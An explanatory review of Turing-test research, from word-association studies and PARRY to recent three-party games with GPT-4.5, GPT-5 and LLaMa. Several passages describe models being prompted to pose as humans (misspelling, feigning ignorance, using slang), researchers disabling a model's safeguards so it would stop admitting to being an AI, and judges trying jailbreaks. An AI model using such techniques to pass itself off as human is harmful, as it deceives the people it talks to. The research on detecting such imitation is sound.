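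The newest of these programs, GPT-3, dates from 2020. GPT-4o later scored between 0.44 and 0.56 on all six tasks, including word association, so machine associations were still not easy for people to spot.

This is partly because the judges missed information in the word pairs. A simple trained program separated the same pairs far more accurately. People may never have had a reason to learn which associations are typical of a machine.

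### Why one "butter" says so little

A single reply gives only limited evidence of its source, even to a judge who knows exactly how people and a model differ. Suppose that 40 percent of people answer "butter" to "bread", and that a model does so in 90 percent of its runs. The model is then 0.90 / 0.40 = 2.25 times as likely as a person to answer "butter", so a judge who starts at even odds should put the chance of a machine at 69 percent after seeing that reply.

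Several replies together are much more informative. If five people each answer separately, the chance that all five say "butter" is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. For five runs of the model it is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent:

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.4^5} = 2.25^5 \approx 58$$

The model is therefore about 58 times as likely as a person to reply "butter" five times in a row. A judge who starts at even odds should be 98 percent sure that the replies came from a machine.

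The five answers have to come from different people. One person who hears "bread" five times will probably repeat their first answer, so five "butters" from a single witness are hardly stronger evidence than one. To test a single witness, the judge should use five different cues and check whether the witness gives the most popular reply to each. The arithmetic is unchanged if the rates are the same for every cue and the replies are independent.

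A judge can learn more from an unusual reply than from "butter". Sixty percent of people say something else, compared with 10 percent of the model's runs, so people are six times as likely as the model to give another word. A judge who knew these figures and attributed every "butter" to the model and every other word to a person would correctly identify 60 percent of the people's replies and 90 percent of the model's, for a detectability of 0.75. Zhang and colleagues' judges didn't have these figures. Each judge also saw replies from several programs mixed together, with a new cue on nearly every trial, and so had little chance to notice that a program was repetitive.

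### Comparing all the replies at once

A more direct method is to collect many replies to each cue from people and from a model, then compare how often each word occurs. The total variation distance measures the gap as the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities for any one set of replies. It runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 1, when the sources never give the same reply. In the bread example, it is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 if people are more likely than the model to give every other reply.

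Comparing human and AI word associations requires a large collection of human replies. The Small World of Words project collected replies to more than 12,000 English cues. About 100 people answered each cue, giving up to three words. In 2025, researchers published a counterpart, the LLM World of Words, with replies from three language models to nearly the same cues.

These collections can also show biases that can't be seen in a single reply. If 10 percent of people answered "woman" to "nurse" and a model did so in 50 percent of its runs, no single reply would be objectionable, but the model would be repeating a stereotype five times as often as people do.

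Two groups of people also differ in their replies, so the distance between people and a model should be compared with the distance between two human groups. Suppose two groups of 100 people respond to the same cue, and 30 people in each group give a reply that nobody in the other group gives. The distance between the groups is then at least 0.30, so a distance of 0.35 between people and a model would be unremarkable for that cue. Researchers can find the right baseline by splitting the human replies into two random halves and comparing them.

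It is also easy to make a model's replies more varied without making them more human. Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how often they produce less likely words. At temperature *T*, the model raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add to 1. Suppose a model produces "butter" 90 percent of the time and each of ten other words 1 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2.4, it produces "butter" about 40 percent of the time, as people do in the example. But it produces each of the other ten words about 6 percent of the time, whereas people would probably say "toast" far more often than "oven".

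A hundred people also reply from different life experiences, while repeated runs of a model all draw on the same training. Giving each run a different persona might help if the personas vary in the ways people do.

### What remains of French's prediction

French was too pessimistic about what a machine could learn without living a human life. Judges accepted Davinci's word associations as often as people's, even though it had no body or childhood. One-word replies are an easier test than French's rating games, but both draw on the same kind of association, and he had expected a machine's associations to be noticeably different from people's.

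He may still be right that a well-prepared judge could expose a machine. His judge polls people first and asks each witness 50 to 100 questions, whereas Zhang and colleagues' judges saw one reply at a time and had no poll. Even modest differences become obvious over enough questions, as the "butter" example shows.

Catching a machine in this way would not necessarily support French's explanation. A model that says "butter" too often may have learned that people also say "toast" and "jam", but choose the most likely word nearly every time. Changing its settings or its prompt could then reduce the problem without giving it any new experience. French's explanation predicts a more specific pattern, in which models differ from people most on cues such as "itch" or "limp", where the associations depend on having a body, and least on cues such as "treaty". Zhang and colleagues found no difference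 between nouns, verbs and adjectives, but each of those groups can include both bodily and abstract words, so their result doesn't show whether this prediction is correct.

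## Conversation read as a transcript and conversation with questions

A conversation gives a judge much more evidence than a single word does, but the extra evidence didn't help the psychiatrists who judged PARRY, the simulated paranoid patient. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes the test.

PARRY searched each sentence from the interviewer for insults, threats and signs of goodwill. An insult such as "You are mentally ill" raised its anger score, and a threat of electric shocks raised its fear score. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list that suited its current scores. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the subject or brought up a new one.

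Eight psychiatrists each interviewed PARRY and a patient by teletype. Colby and Hilf did not tell them that one of the two was a program, because they wanted to avoid irrelevant questions. They then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists, telling them that one transcript in each pair came from a computer. Of the 41 who answered, 21 (51 percent) picked out the computer correctly. Psychiatrists might not know what programs are like, so they also sent the pairs to 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who answered, 32 (48 percent) were correct. With samples this small, the true rate could be as high as 66 percent for psychiatrists and 60 percent for computer scientists.

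In one transcript, the doctor asks why people stare at the patient, and PARRY replies "What about my looks?" When the doctor asks how it likes the hospital, it says it doesn't communicate very much with others. Neither reply answers the question, but a doctor who believes the patient is paranoid has little reason to ask again. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing did the interviewing.

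### Offline chats in which nobody was suspicious

The offline conversation task that Zhang and colleagues ran fifty years later has the same limitation. They collected 510 chats, each 24 messages long, between two people, a person and a program, or two programs. Each chat started from one of ten topics: fashion, politics, books, sports, general entertainment, music, science, technology, food or movies.

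The people in these chats were simply told to write as if they were texting a friend or a stranger. The programs in the main results were Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and two versions of GPT-3.

Judges often saw only the beginning of a chat, because the researchers showed them one of eight lengths, from the first 3 messages to the full 24 in steps of three. If all eight lengths were equally common, judges read an average of 13.5 messages.

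The overall rates, with 66 percent of people and 53 percent of machines judged human, hide large differences between the kinds of chat:

| Speaker | Talking to | Judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 64% |
| Person | Machine | 68% |
| Machine | Person | 44% |
| Machine | Machine | 57% |
| BlenderBot | Person | 49% |
| BlenderBot | BlenderBot | 67% |

When BlenderBot talked to itself, judges called it human 67 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that judges found it more human than humans, but a three-point difference could be chance. When BlenderBot talked to a person, judges called it human 49 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for people in mixed chats.

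Reading more messages helped judges surprisingly little. They became slightly better at recognising people and slightly less likely to mistake a machine for a person. A small set of 48-message chats also included the newer models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and LLaMA 3.3, which imitated people well, but less well at the full length.

The topic may have mattered more. Detectability ranged from 0.53 for music to 0.60 for technology. If the verdicts were split evenly among ten topics, chance alone would separate the highest and lowest scores by 0.04 or 0.05. The actual gap of 0.07 suggests a real difference between topics, though probably a smaller one than 0.07.

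### Machines were easier to spot when they talked to people

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, judges recognised 43 percent of machines in chats between two machines and 56 percent in chats with a person. This is the main pattern in the table, but the manuscript of September 2025 describes it the wrong way round. Zhang and colleagues write that judges were more likely to identify machines in machine-only chats, and suggest that machines may write in a more human-like way when they talk to people.

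The overall score confirms that the figures are right and the sentence is wrong. If the three kinds of chat were equally common, two thirds of the machine speakers came from machine-only chats, since each of those has two. The overall recognition rate should then be

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 43\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 56\% \approx 47\%$$

which is the rate they report. Swapping the two figures would give about 52 percent. BlenderBot's results also run in the same direction as the figures.

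The mistake seems to have grown over time. In the second version of the study, Zhang and colleagues already had the wrong sentence, but they followed it with an explanation that fits the data, that machines give themselves away more often when talking to people. In the later manuscript, they replaced that explanation with one that matches the wrong sentence.

Detectability was 0.62 in mixed chats and about 0.54 in the rest. One plausible reason is that a mixed chat puts a person's messages next to the machine's, which makes the difference easier to see.

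People also ask follow-up questions that a machine may handle badly. In one chat, a person tells a version of GPT-3 about several video games and keeps asking what it plays. Five of its twelve replies say that it enjoys "games that require a lot of thinking". In a chat with another person, BlenderBot plays a parent whose son has just got into college, then adds that a nearby university dates from 1885. Two copies of BlenderBot could write equally odd replies to each other without either one pointing this out. In one of their chats, they play strangers in Ohio and Florida who discuss a video game they might play when they meet the following week.

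### The researchers removed some of the worst machine chats

Another possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues filtered some machine-only chats but none of the mixed ones. When two copies of GPT-3 talked to each other, they sometimes ended the chat early or got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers discarded those chats and generated new ones. In one discarded chat, the last 17 of the 24 messages all contain the same sentence about the Founding Fathers' dedication to liberty and justice.

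Selection can't explain the whole pattern. The researchers kept every chat between two BlenderBots, and BlenderBot still passed 18 points more often in those chats than in its chats with people. But selection may explain a good part of the gap for GPT-3. The repetitive chat about video games stayed in the data because one speaker was human.

The filter was also lenient. The researchers counted one chat between two copies of GPT-3 as successful even though both speakers recommended *The Maze Runner* in identical words, a few messages apart.

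For GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and LLaMA 3.3, the researchers automated the process. Before each reply, the program drew a target length at random from the lengths of real people's messages. If the reply was longer, the program cut it at a suitable punctuation mark and gave the model only the shortened version as the chat continued. When LLaMA produced an empty reply, the researchers generated the chat again. They left out another chatbot, DialoGPT, because its conversations were too poor. They didn't correct or filter anything people wrote.

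These choices can change the results considerably. Suppose the researchers discarded one machine-only chat in five and judges would have recognised every machine in those chats. The recognition rate would then have been 54 percent instead of 43:

$$0.8\times 43\% + 0.2\times 100\% \approx 54\%$$

In the second version, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that discarding chats favours the machines, but argue that such obvious repetition would be easy to fix. That is a reasonable defence when testing whether machines could deceive people, since a scammer could also write a short program that blocks repeated sentences and trims long replies. The defence is weaker when judging how well a model converses, because the model itself produced the repetition.

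### Ten live games

Zhang and colleagues ran the live version on a phone app, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the machine witness. The app limited each game to 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges, chosen at random. The judges identified the person and the machine correctly every time.

This perfect score comes from ten games among twenty people, averaging only 2.5 exchanges per game. In seven games, the machine posed as a human. In the other three, the person posed as a machine while the machine tried to prove it was one.

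| Who was pretending | Games | Correct | 95 percent interval for the judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine, posing as human | 7 | 7 | 59% to 100% |
| The person, posing as a machine | 3 | 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Both kinds together | 10 | 10 | 69% to 100% |

Judges who were guessing would get all seven games right only once in 128 attempts, so they could almost certainly tell GPT-3.5 from a person to some extent. But the interval for the machine's win rate in those games extends up to 41 percent. The three games with people posing as machines show very little, since guessing would produce the same result one time in eight.

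The people in those three games weren't very convincing when they pretended to be machines. When a judge asked both players how old they were, the machine answered that it had no age because it was an artificial intelligence program, while the person wrote "I am forever young". Turing had expected people to do badly at this, though he thought slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give them away.

In the seven games where the machine posed as a human, it had an invented life story. One sample prompt describes Mia, a 31-year-old chef whose brother is an organic farmer, and requires each answer to be under 15 words. In another game, the judge asked both witnesses to name a project they had done with AI. The person wrote "Object recognition". The machine used 23 words to say that it hadn't worked on one but knew how AI could help analyse neural data.

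In the offline test, GPT-3.5 had been slightly easier to recognise than BlenderBot but harder to recognise than most of the other programs. Something about the live test must have made it easier to catch, unless the small number of games is misleading.

The side-by-side format probably isn't enough to explain the difference. If the live judges had been only as perceptive as the people who read mixed chats, signal detection theory predicts that they would have chosen correctly in about 67 percent of games. Their chance of getting all seven right would have been about 6 percent.

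Zhang and colleagues suggest several other reasons. Live judges could ask about personal matters such as age and family. Some questions produced refusals that identified the model as an AI. The model's answers also differed from people's in length and timing, even though the researchers had set a word limit and added delays to imitate typing. A judge could have identified the model from those differences without asking a clever question.

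### A different model without safeguards

Refusals are a problem for a test of imitation because a model that could otherwise pass may identify itself as an AI. Zhang and colleagues therefore disabled the safeguards on Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct and ran a follow-up with it. Twenty-eight people took part in 188 trials of up to eight exchanges, and the judges no longer got every trial right.

The safeguards may have made the machine easier to identify. But the researchers also switched from GPT-3.5 to LLaMA 3, which may be better at imitating people. Testing one model with and without its safeguards would separate the two explanations.

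A perfect score also becomes less likely as the number of games grows. A judge who is right 95 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of a perfect score over ten games, but almost no chance of a perfect score over 188 games. Perfect accuracy could therefore have ended even if the machine had become no harder to detect.

Judges in the follow-up got better at detecting the machine with more exchanges, while the offline judges gained very little from reading more messages. This suggests that extra messages are more useful to judges who can decide what to ask next.

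### Readers and questioners with the same transcripts

Zhang and colleagues used different chats in their offline and live tests, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from being able to ask questions. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*. They took 500 transcripts, half with human witnesses and half with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA, from more than 6,000 live two-party games that Jones and Bergen had run in 2023. They then had 109 psychology students read 50 transcripts each.

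The original questioners judged 64.8 percent of these witnesses correctly, but the readers, who saw the same questions and answers, were right only 48.6 percent of the time. The readers still recognised ELIZA 85 percent of the time, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

Readers did worst with the best version of GPT-4. They judged it human 78 percent of the time, compared with 58.2 percent for real people, although it had fooled the questioners about half the time. The resulting sensitivity (d′) of about −0.57 means that readers noticed a difference but interpreted it backwards. One likely cause is that they took an informal tone as a sign of a person. Many said afterwards that they had first looked for formal writing or good grammar and later became suspicious of too much slang. Their accuracy improved slightly as they went on, even though nobody told them whether they were right.

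Readers did worse on longer transcripts, although more conversation might be expected to provide more evidence. Rathi and colleagues point out that questioners could end a game early, and probably did so when a witness had given a revealing answer. The shorter transcripts may therefore have been easier to judge.

The large gap between readers and questioners may not be due entirely to asking questions. The questioners came from social media and had chosen to play, while the readers were students who took part for course credit. The questioners could also see how long each reply took. But the readers were about as good as the questioners at recognising people and ELIZA, and did worse only on the GPT models. A group that was just less motivated would probably have done worse on all of them. Randomly assigning people from one group to question or read would show more clearly how much asking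 questions helps.

Language models were even less accurate than the students. GPT-4 was right 36.4 percent of the time, and it called the best GPT-4 witness human twice as often as real people (71 against 35 percent). In a small trial with 50 transcripts, GPT-4 could see its earlier verdicts, and its accuracy rose to 58 percent. That is about nine points above the students' accuracy of 48.6 percent, though with only 50 transcripts the difference could be chance. Rathi and colleagues say that GPT-4 matched the students' accuracy, which they give as 58.2 percent, but that figure is how often the students judged real people human.

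A statistical method was 69 percent accurate, better than either group of people. It makes small changes to a message and measures how much less predictable the text becomes, because a language model's wording tends to be more predictable than close alternatives. However, the researchers chose the cut-off between human and machine using the same 500 transcripts, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

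Someone who suspects that an account is a machine should therefore question it instead of just rereading its old messages. Questioning doesn't always work, though. Jones and Bergen's judges could ask GPT-4.5 anything and still picked it as the human in 73 percent of games.

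## Live tests against a human rival

In the first large live tests of language models, each judge talked to only one witness. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game that drew more than 1.5 million players in a month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a chatbot and then guessed which it was. Players had 20 seconds to write each message, with a limit of 100 characters, so each side usually had time for four or five.

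Players recognised 73 percent of the people and 60 percent of the bots, so the bots passed as human 40 percent of the time. People would probably have scored higher if some players had not pretended to be bots.

Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a two-party test on a public website. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they then paid 500 online workers to play one five-minute round each. Judges called the witnesses human this often:

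| Witness | Public website, 2023 | Paid workers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

People scored almost the same in both tests, and so did ELIZA, so the two groups of judges were probably about equally hard to fool. GPT-3.5 did much better in the second test, probably mainly because it was given a version of the prompt that had worked best for GPT-4 in the first. It was also a newer version of the model, which may have helped.

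The title of the 2024 paper overstates its result. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, which is not significantly different from chance, but they called people human significantly more often. They could tell the two apart a little, with a detectability of about 0.57 and a d′ of about 0.34.

### A person and a machine on one screen

For their three-party test, Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online workers. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge's screen showed a conversation with a person on one side and a conversation with a machine on the other. After five minutes, or earlier if the judge was ready, the judge chose the side that seemed human and gave a reason. The machines' replies were delayed according to the length of the messages, because instant answers would have revealed which side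 was the machine.

The 1,023 games came out as follows:

| Machine | Wins against undergraduates | Wins against paid workers | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 36% |
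| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 21% |

(The overall rates are the published ones. Those for GPT-4.5 without persona and GPT-4o are a point off what the counts give.)

The judges usually recognized ELIZA as a machine, as they should have. Surprisingly, GPT-4o did no better than this program from the 1960s. But GPT-4o had no persona, so the result doesn't show that it is a poor imitator. Jones and Bergen report that in a two-party test with a persona, judges called it human 77 percent of the time.

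Every machine did worse against the undergraduates, who may have been better judges. They were more accurate than the paid workers with all but one kind of question, so their choice of questions can't fully explain the difference. But they were also questioning fellow students, which may have made the human witness easier to recognise. Having undergraduates judge games in which the human witness is an online worker would help separate the two explanations.

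### What the persona prompt asked for

Even without a persona, the models got a lot of help from their prompt. It stated that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. It also included the instructions given to the human witnesses, a description of the screen, recent news, and facts that the other players would know, such as the pay or the current psychology courses.

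The persona prompt added a character for the model to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of its games with the persona and 36 percent without it, while LLaMa won 56 percent with it and 38 percent without. The researchers assigned machines to games at random, so the prompt must have caused most of that difference.

To create such a character, the prompt for the 2024 test told GPT-4 to write very briefly, misspell some words, not take the game too seriously and pretend not to know too much, especially about languages and maths. For each game, the program added a common American name and a city where someone was likely to be awake and online at that hour. Jones and Bergen had revised the prompt repeatedly after reading transcripts and verdicts from earlier games, so it included much of what they had learned about how judges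 decide.

One objection is that the prompt, rather than the model, deserves the credit for a pass. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no special prompt. This is a good answer if the concern is deception, but it is less convincing if the pass is supposed to be evidence of intelligence, because people had done a large part of the task by working out what would seem human.

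Bergen more or less accepts this. In UC San Diego's article on the study, he says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that requires.

### Winning too often

GPT-4.5 with the persona passed, if passing means that judges could not reliably pick out the person, but it won too often to be indistinguishable from people. Judges mistook it for the person 73 percent of the time, so reversing their verdicts would give the right answer that often. Its win rate was 23 points above chance and ELIZA's was 27 points below, which means the verdicts separated GPT-4.5 from people almost as well as they separated ELIZA.

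Reversing the verdicts works only for someone who already knows which machine is being tested, because the reversed verdicts would be right just 23 percent of the time against ELIZA.

Jones and Bergen defend the result by pointing out that two real people wouldn't split their games evenly either, since one might be funnier or more open and win most of them. This is a fair point, and it suggests thinking of GPT-4.5 as one unusually convincing person. But a typical person wins half of their games against other people, and we don't know how many people could win 73 percent. We can't work this out from the study, because each participant was a witness in only four games, all against machines.

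The human witnesses were also not given a character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. But nobody tells people how to seem human in ordinary life, so for fraud the comparison that matters is with people who are just being themselves. If one of two strangers were this model and the other a person, someone who trusted whichever sounded more human would do worse than by tossing a coin.

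In the 2024 test, two judges misread slow replies in opposite ways. One was completely certain that GPT-4 was a person because it took a while to answer, apparently to look up Addis Ababa. The researchers had programmed a delay into its messages. Another judge was just as certain that a real person was an AI, because the replies were slow and the person wouldn't name the place where they grew up.

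### Small talk and stranger questions

In the three-party test, judges made small talk in 61 percent of games, asking about the witnesses' day or job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 percent of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined.

Small talk was the most common approach but not the most accurate. Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions. They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face that they can easily imitate these experiences.

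This doesn't prove that nonsense works, because few judges tried it and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The same problem arises in the 2024 test, where judges who accused the witness of being an AI were right in 80 percent of games, compared with about 60 percent on average. Many of them had presumably made the accusation because they had already noticed something.

The two studies also differ on how useful it is to ask about human experiences. In 2024, judges who did so were right 75 percent of the time, close to the 78 percent for logic and maths. In the later three-party test, the topic was among the least useful. The newer models may be better at discussing experiences, or the 2024 figure may have been high because a third of the machines in that test were ELIZA, which can't discuss them at all.

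The reasons judges gave most often for their verdicts concerned language (27 percent), such as a witness making a typo, and the flow of the conversation (23 percent). Many just had a feeling. Verdicts tended to be more accurate when judges based them on how a witness handled questions, such as always answering with another question, or on a witness not knowing something an AI would know.

Typos are poor evidence that a chat partner is human, because the researchers tell the models to make them. In 26,000 chats from *Human or Not?* in which a player commented on spelling, players recognised the bot only 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. Jannai and colleagues suspect that players saw a mistake in the bot's message and concluded that it was human. Questions about wars and other conflicts between countries raised the recognition rate to 68 percent, perhaps because the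 bots lacked recent news, while questions about personal opinions and relationships made no difference.

Even ELIZA's wins were partly due to judges' ideas about AI. Some judges picked it as the human because it seemed sarcastic or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. ELIZA ignores what people tell it, unlike the polite assistants these judges were probably used to.

### Three times as long

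The 2025 version of the study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, included no games longer than five minutes. The version published in May 2026 adds 396 games with 205 paid online workers. Each game lasted exactly fifteen minutes, and judges could not stop early. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place with the same persona prompt.

| Machine | Wins in 15-minute games | Win rate | Win rate against paid workers in 5 minutes |
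|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 of 150 | 59% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 84 of 151 | 56% | 65% |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 17% | 27% |

GPT-5 and LLaMa both passed again. GPT-5's rate of 59 percent was barely significantly above 50 percent after Jones and Bergen corrected for the number of tests they ran. It was also well below GPT-4.5's 76 percent with paid workers, but the model and the time limit both changed, so we can't tell which explains the difference.

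LLaMa and ELIZA are more useful here because they played both versions. Each lost about ten points in the longer games. Neither drop is significant by itself, but if the extra time made no difference, two drops this large would happen together only about 2 percent of the time. That figure assumes that every game was independent, and the comparison wasn't planned in advance. The workers in the later study may also have had more experience with AI. Still, the drops are some evidence that judges do better with more time, though not nearly well enough to tell LLaMa from a human.

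Jones and Bergen found no effect of the number of messages within the fifteen-minute games. This doesn't show whether more time matters, because all of those judges had the same amount of time and some typed more.

### Why another test caught the machine almost every time

Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's instructions more closely and got nearly the opposite result. In their untimed three-party test, GPT-4-Turbo misled only one judge in 37 games. Even allowing for the small sample, the model's true win rate is unlikely to be above 14 percent. They also ran Turing's original game, with a man and a woman, as the benchmark for the machine.

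Jones and Bergen cite another three-party test, in which judges also identified ChatGPT-4 as the machine more than 90 percent of the time.

The most obvious difference is that GPT-4-Turbo is an older model than GPT-4.5, but that alone can't explain a gap of 70 points. In the 2024 two-party test, GPT-4 with a good persona was judged human only slightly less often than a person was. If judges had been equally good at telling the two apart when they could compare them side by side, signal detection theory predicts that GPT-4 would have won about 40 percent of three-party games.

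The prompt could account for much of the rest. GPT-4.5 won half as often without its persona, and GPT-4o without one won only 21 percent of the time. A GPT-4 model could therefore win only about 20 percent of the time if its prompt suited the judges less well than Jones and Bergen's did.

Better judges could lower the machine's win rate a little further, since the undergraduates let GPT-4o win only 9 of 54 games (17 percent). But even judges that good would have only about a 1 percent chance of catching the machine in at least 36 of 37 games. Something else must have helped, and the best candidate is the lack of a time limit, because judges who can keep asking until they are sure should make fewer mistakes. Jones and Bergen also didn't pay their judges extra for being right, so some may have settled for a guess when the five minutes ran out.

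The two results don't contradict each other. Temtsin and colleagues showed that people with enough time can identify GPT-4-Turbo as the machine, and Jones and Bergen showed that newer models with a carefully chosen persona can fool ordinary people for fifteen minutes. We can't tell from either result how GPT-5 with the persona prompt would do in an untimed game. Testing that would be the most useful next experiment, ideally with GPT-4-Turbo playing under the same rules so that only the model changes.

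### Untimed games in Finnish

The closest experiment to that one is a Finnish test from May 2026. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail it. Models have much less Finnish than English to learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In earlier research with the same kind of game, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

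Each of 36 participants judged one game while answering someone else's questions in another. Each of the judge's questions went to both a person and the model, and their answers appeared at the same time. The judge gave a final verdict after asking at least three questions. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

Judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Segersven and Henttonen call this a pass because it doesn't differ significantly from chance. With so few games, though, ChatGPT 5.2's true win rate in decided games could be from about 31 to 66 percent. The study also didn't include a weak machine like ELIZA to check that the judges could catch one. Still, the result makes it unlikely that judges would have caught ChatGPT 5.2 nearly every time, which Temtsin and colleagues' judges did with GPT-4-Turbo.

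But half of the judges asked five questions or fewer, about as many as fit into a five-minute chat, and they spent part of the time answering questions themselves. The design also removed some clues. The program told the model how long the person's answer was and asked for one of about that length, and it showed both answers together, which hid any difference in speed. Zhang and colleagues thought that length and timing might have given GPT-3.5 away in their ten live games.

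Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The suggested prompt cast the imitator as a Finnish student or young worker who types fast on a phone, leaves sentences unfinished, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. It also included instructions to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly approval, which are typical of chatbot writing.

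So at least one newer model can work out what appearing human takes when asked directly. This weakens Bergen's point but doesn't refute it, because GPT-4.5 without a persona had to work out a character while playing, without being asked to plan one first. It would be easy to have GPT-4.5's successors write their own prompts in English and see whether they match the researchers' persona.

The model's slang usually fooled the judges. In 23 rounds, judges cited colloquial Finnish as a reason to think that an answer came from a person. They were right in 2 of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The model said not to worry so much about what others think, in casual Finnish with a comma missing. The human recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the model for the human because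 of the casual wording and the missing comma.

This is hard to reconcile with Jones and Bergen's argument that superficial tricks can make a machine fail but can't be enough for it to win, because it has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. If judges treat slang as the mark of a person, a machine that uses more slang than most people will beat most of them. The Finnish judges who relied on language did significantly worse than chance. Those who looked for memories, tastes or signs of a personal life did slightly better than chance. So did those who tested known weaknesses of language models, although their advantage just missed significance.

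Segersven and Henttonen conclude that whether a machine passes depends on the community as well as the machine. They mention a similar test among rock climbers, in which a language model used the slang and facts correctly but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. French would have predicted this pattern, which suggests that a model may pass as an average young adult long before it passes as a member of a group with unusual experiences.

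The live tests by Jones and Bergen and by Segersven and Henttonen cover GPT-4.5, GPT-5, ChatGPT 5.2 and LLaMa-3.1-405B in three-party games, along with older models. The newest of these, ChatGPT 5.2, came out in December 2025. Later models may well imitate people better, but GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, so a new model won't necessarily beat the last one.

Some newer experiments also change the format of the test. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put people and language models into chat rooms of four for three minutes, then asked all of them to name the humans. Participants sometimes mistook models for people. Nobody knew how many humans were in the room, so participants lacked the main advantage that judges have in a three-party test.

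### When the judge knows the person

In all of these games the human rival was a stranger to the judge, or at most a student from the same university, so a model only had to seem human. Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder in their Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine imitates a particular person and the judge is that person's friend or colleague.

Researchers built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of that person's private messages. In 20 rounds of up to ten minutes, friends and colleagues chatted with both the researcher and the system, and had to say which was the real person. They chose the system 7 times. In another 10 rounds, the system faced a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and judges chose the system 7 times.

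Neither result differs significantly from chance. In the rounds against the real researcher, the system's true win rate could be anywhere from 15 to 59 percent, so it may have been a rather poor imitation or a very good one. The 7 wins out of 10 are even weaker evidence, though it is striking that a machine could compete with the researcher's own friends.

The rules kept judges from asking the questions most likely to expose the machine. Each round had a set topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, partly so that judges wouldn't ask things like what they had given the person for their birthday. Wellyanto and colleagues say the game would often have been trivial without that rule, but a suspicious friend would ask exactly those questions. A machine with ten years of messages might be able to answer the one about the birthday present, but it would be less likely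 to answer correctly about something that happened in person and that nobody wrote down.

In another test, also based on ten years of one person's messages, judges ranked possible replies by how likely that person was to have written them. The imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances, who could usually recognize them.

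## Whether better judges would still be fooled

Acquaintances recognised imitations that fooled strangers because they knew the person being imitated. Judges who don't know the witness can still improve by learning about AI, practising, or leaving the verdict to a program.

### Experts and judges with practice

Zhang and colleagues gave the three language tasks to 33 AI experts. The experts recognised more of the machine answers than other judges did, and about the same share of the human ones. If they had only been quicker to say "machine", they would also have misjudged more people. In the conversation task, for example, ordinary judges recognised 47 percent of the machines and 66 percent of the people. By signal detection theory, if they had recognised 60 percent of the machines only by saying "machine" more readily, they would have recognised about 53 percent of the people. The experts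 did not recognise significantly fewer people than ordinary judges did, though 33 experts are too few to rule out a smaller drop.

Expertise may include knowing which clues are out of date. GPT-4's answers about short stories were much longer than people's, so length gave them away. GPT-5's were not, but Zhao and colleagues found that many people still treated a long answer as a sign of AI. Dense punctuation and a lack of typos had become better clues, and people who often used chatbots relied on those instead. They were more accurate than others when asked to find the AI's answer, but not when asked to find the human's.

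Experience with chatbots helps less when the machine's usual style is hidden. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Turing Bench* that Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between chatbot use and accuracy in their live games. The machines in those games were instructed to sound human, and the best of them also had a persona, whereas GPT-5 had no such instruction in the short-story test.

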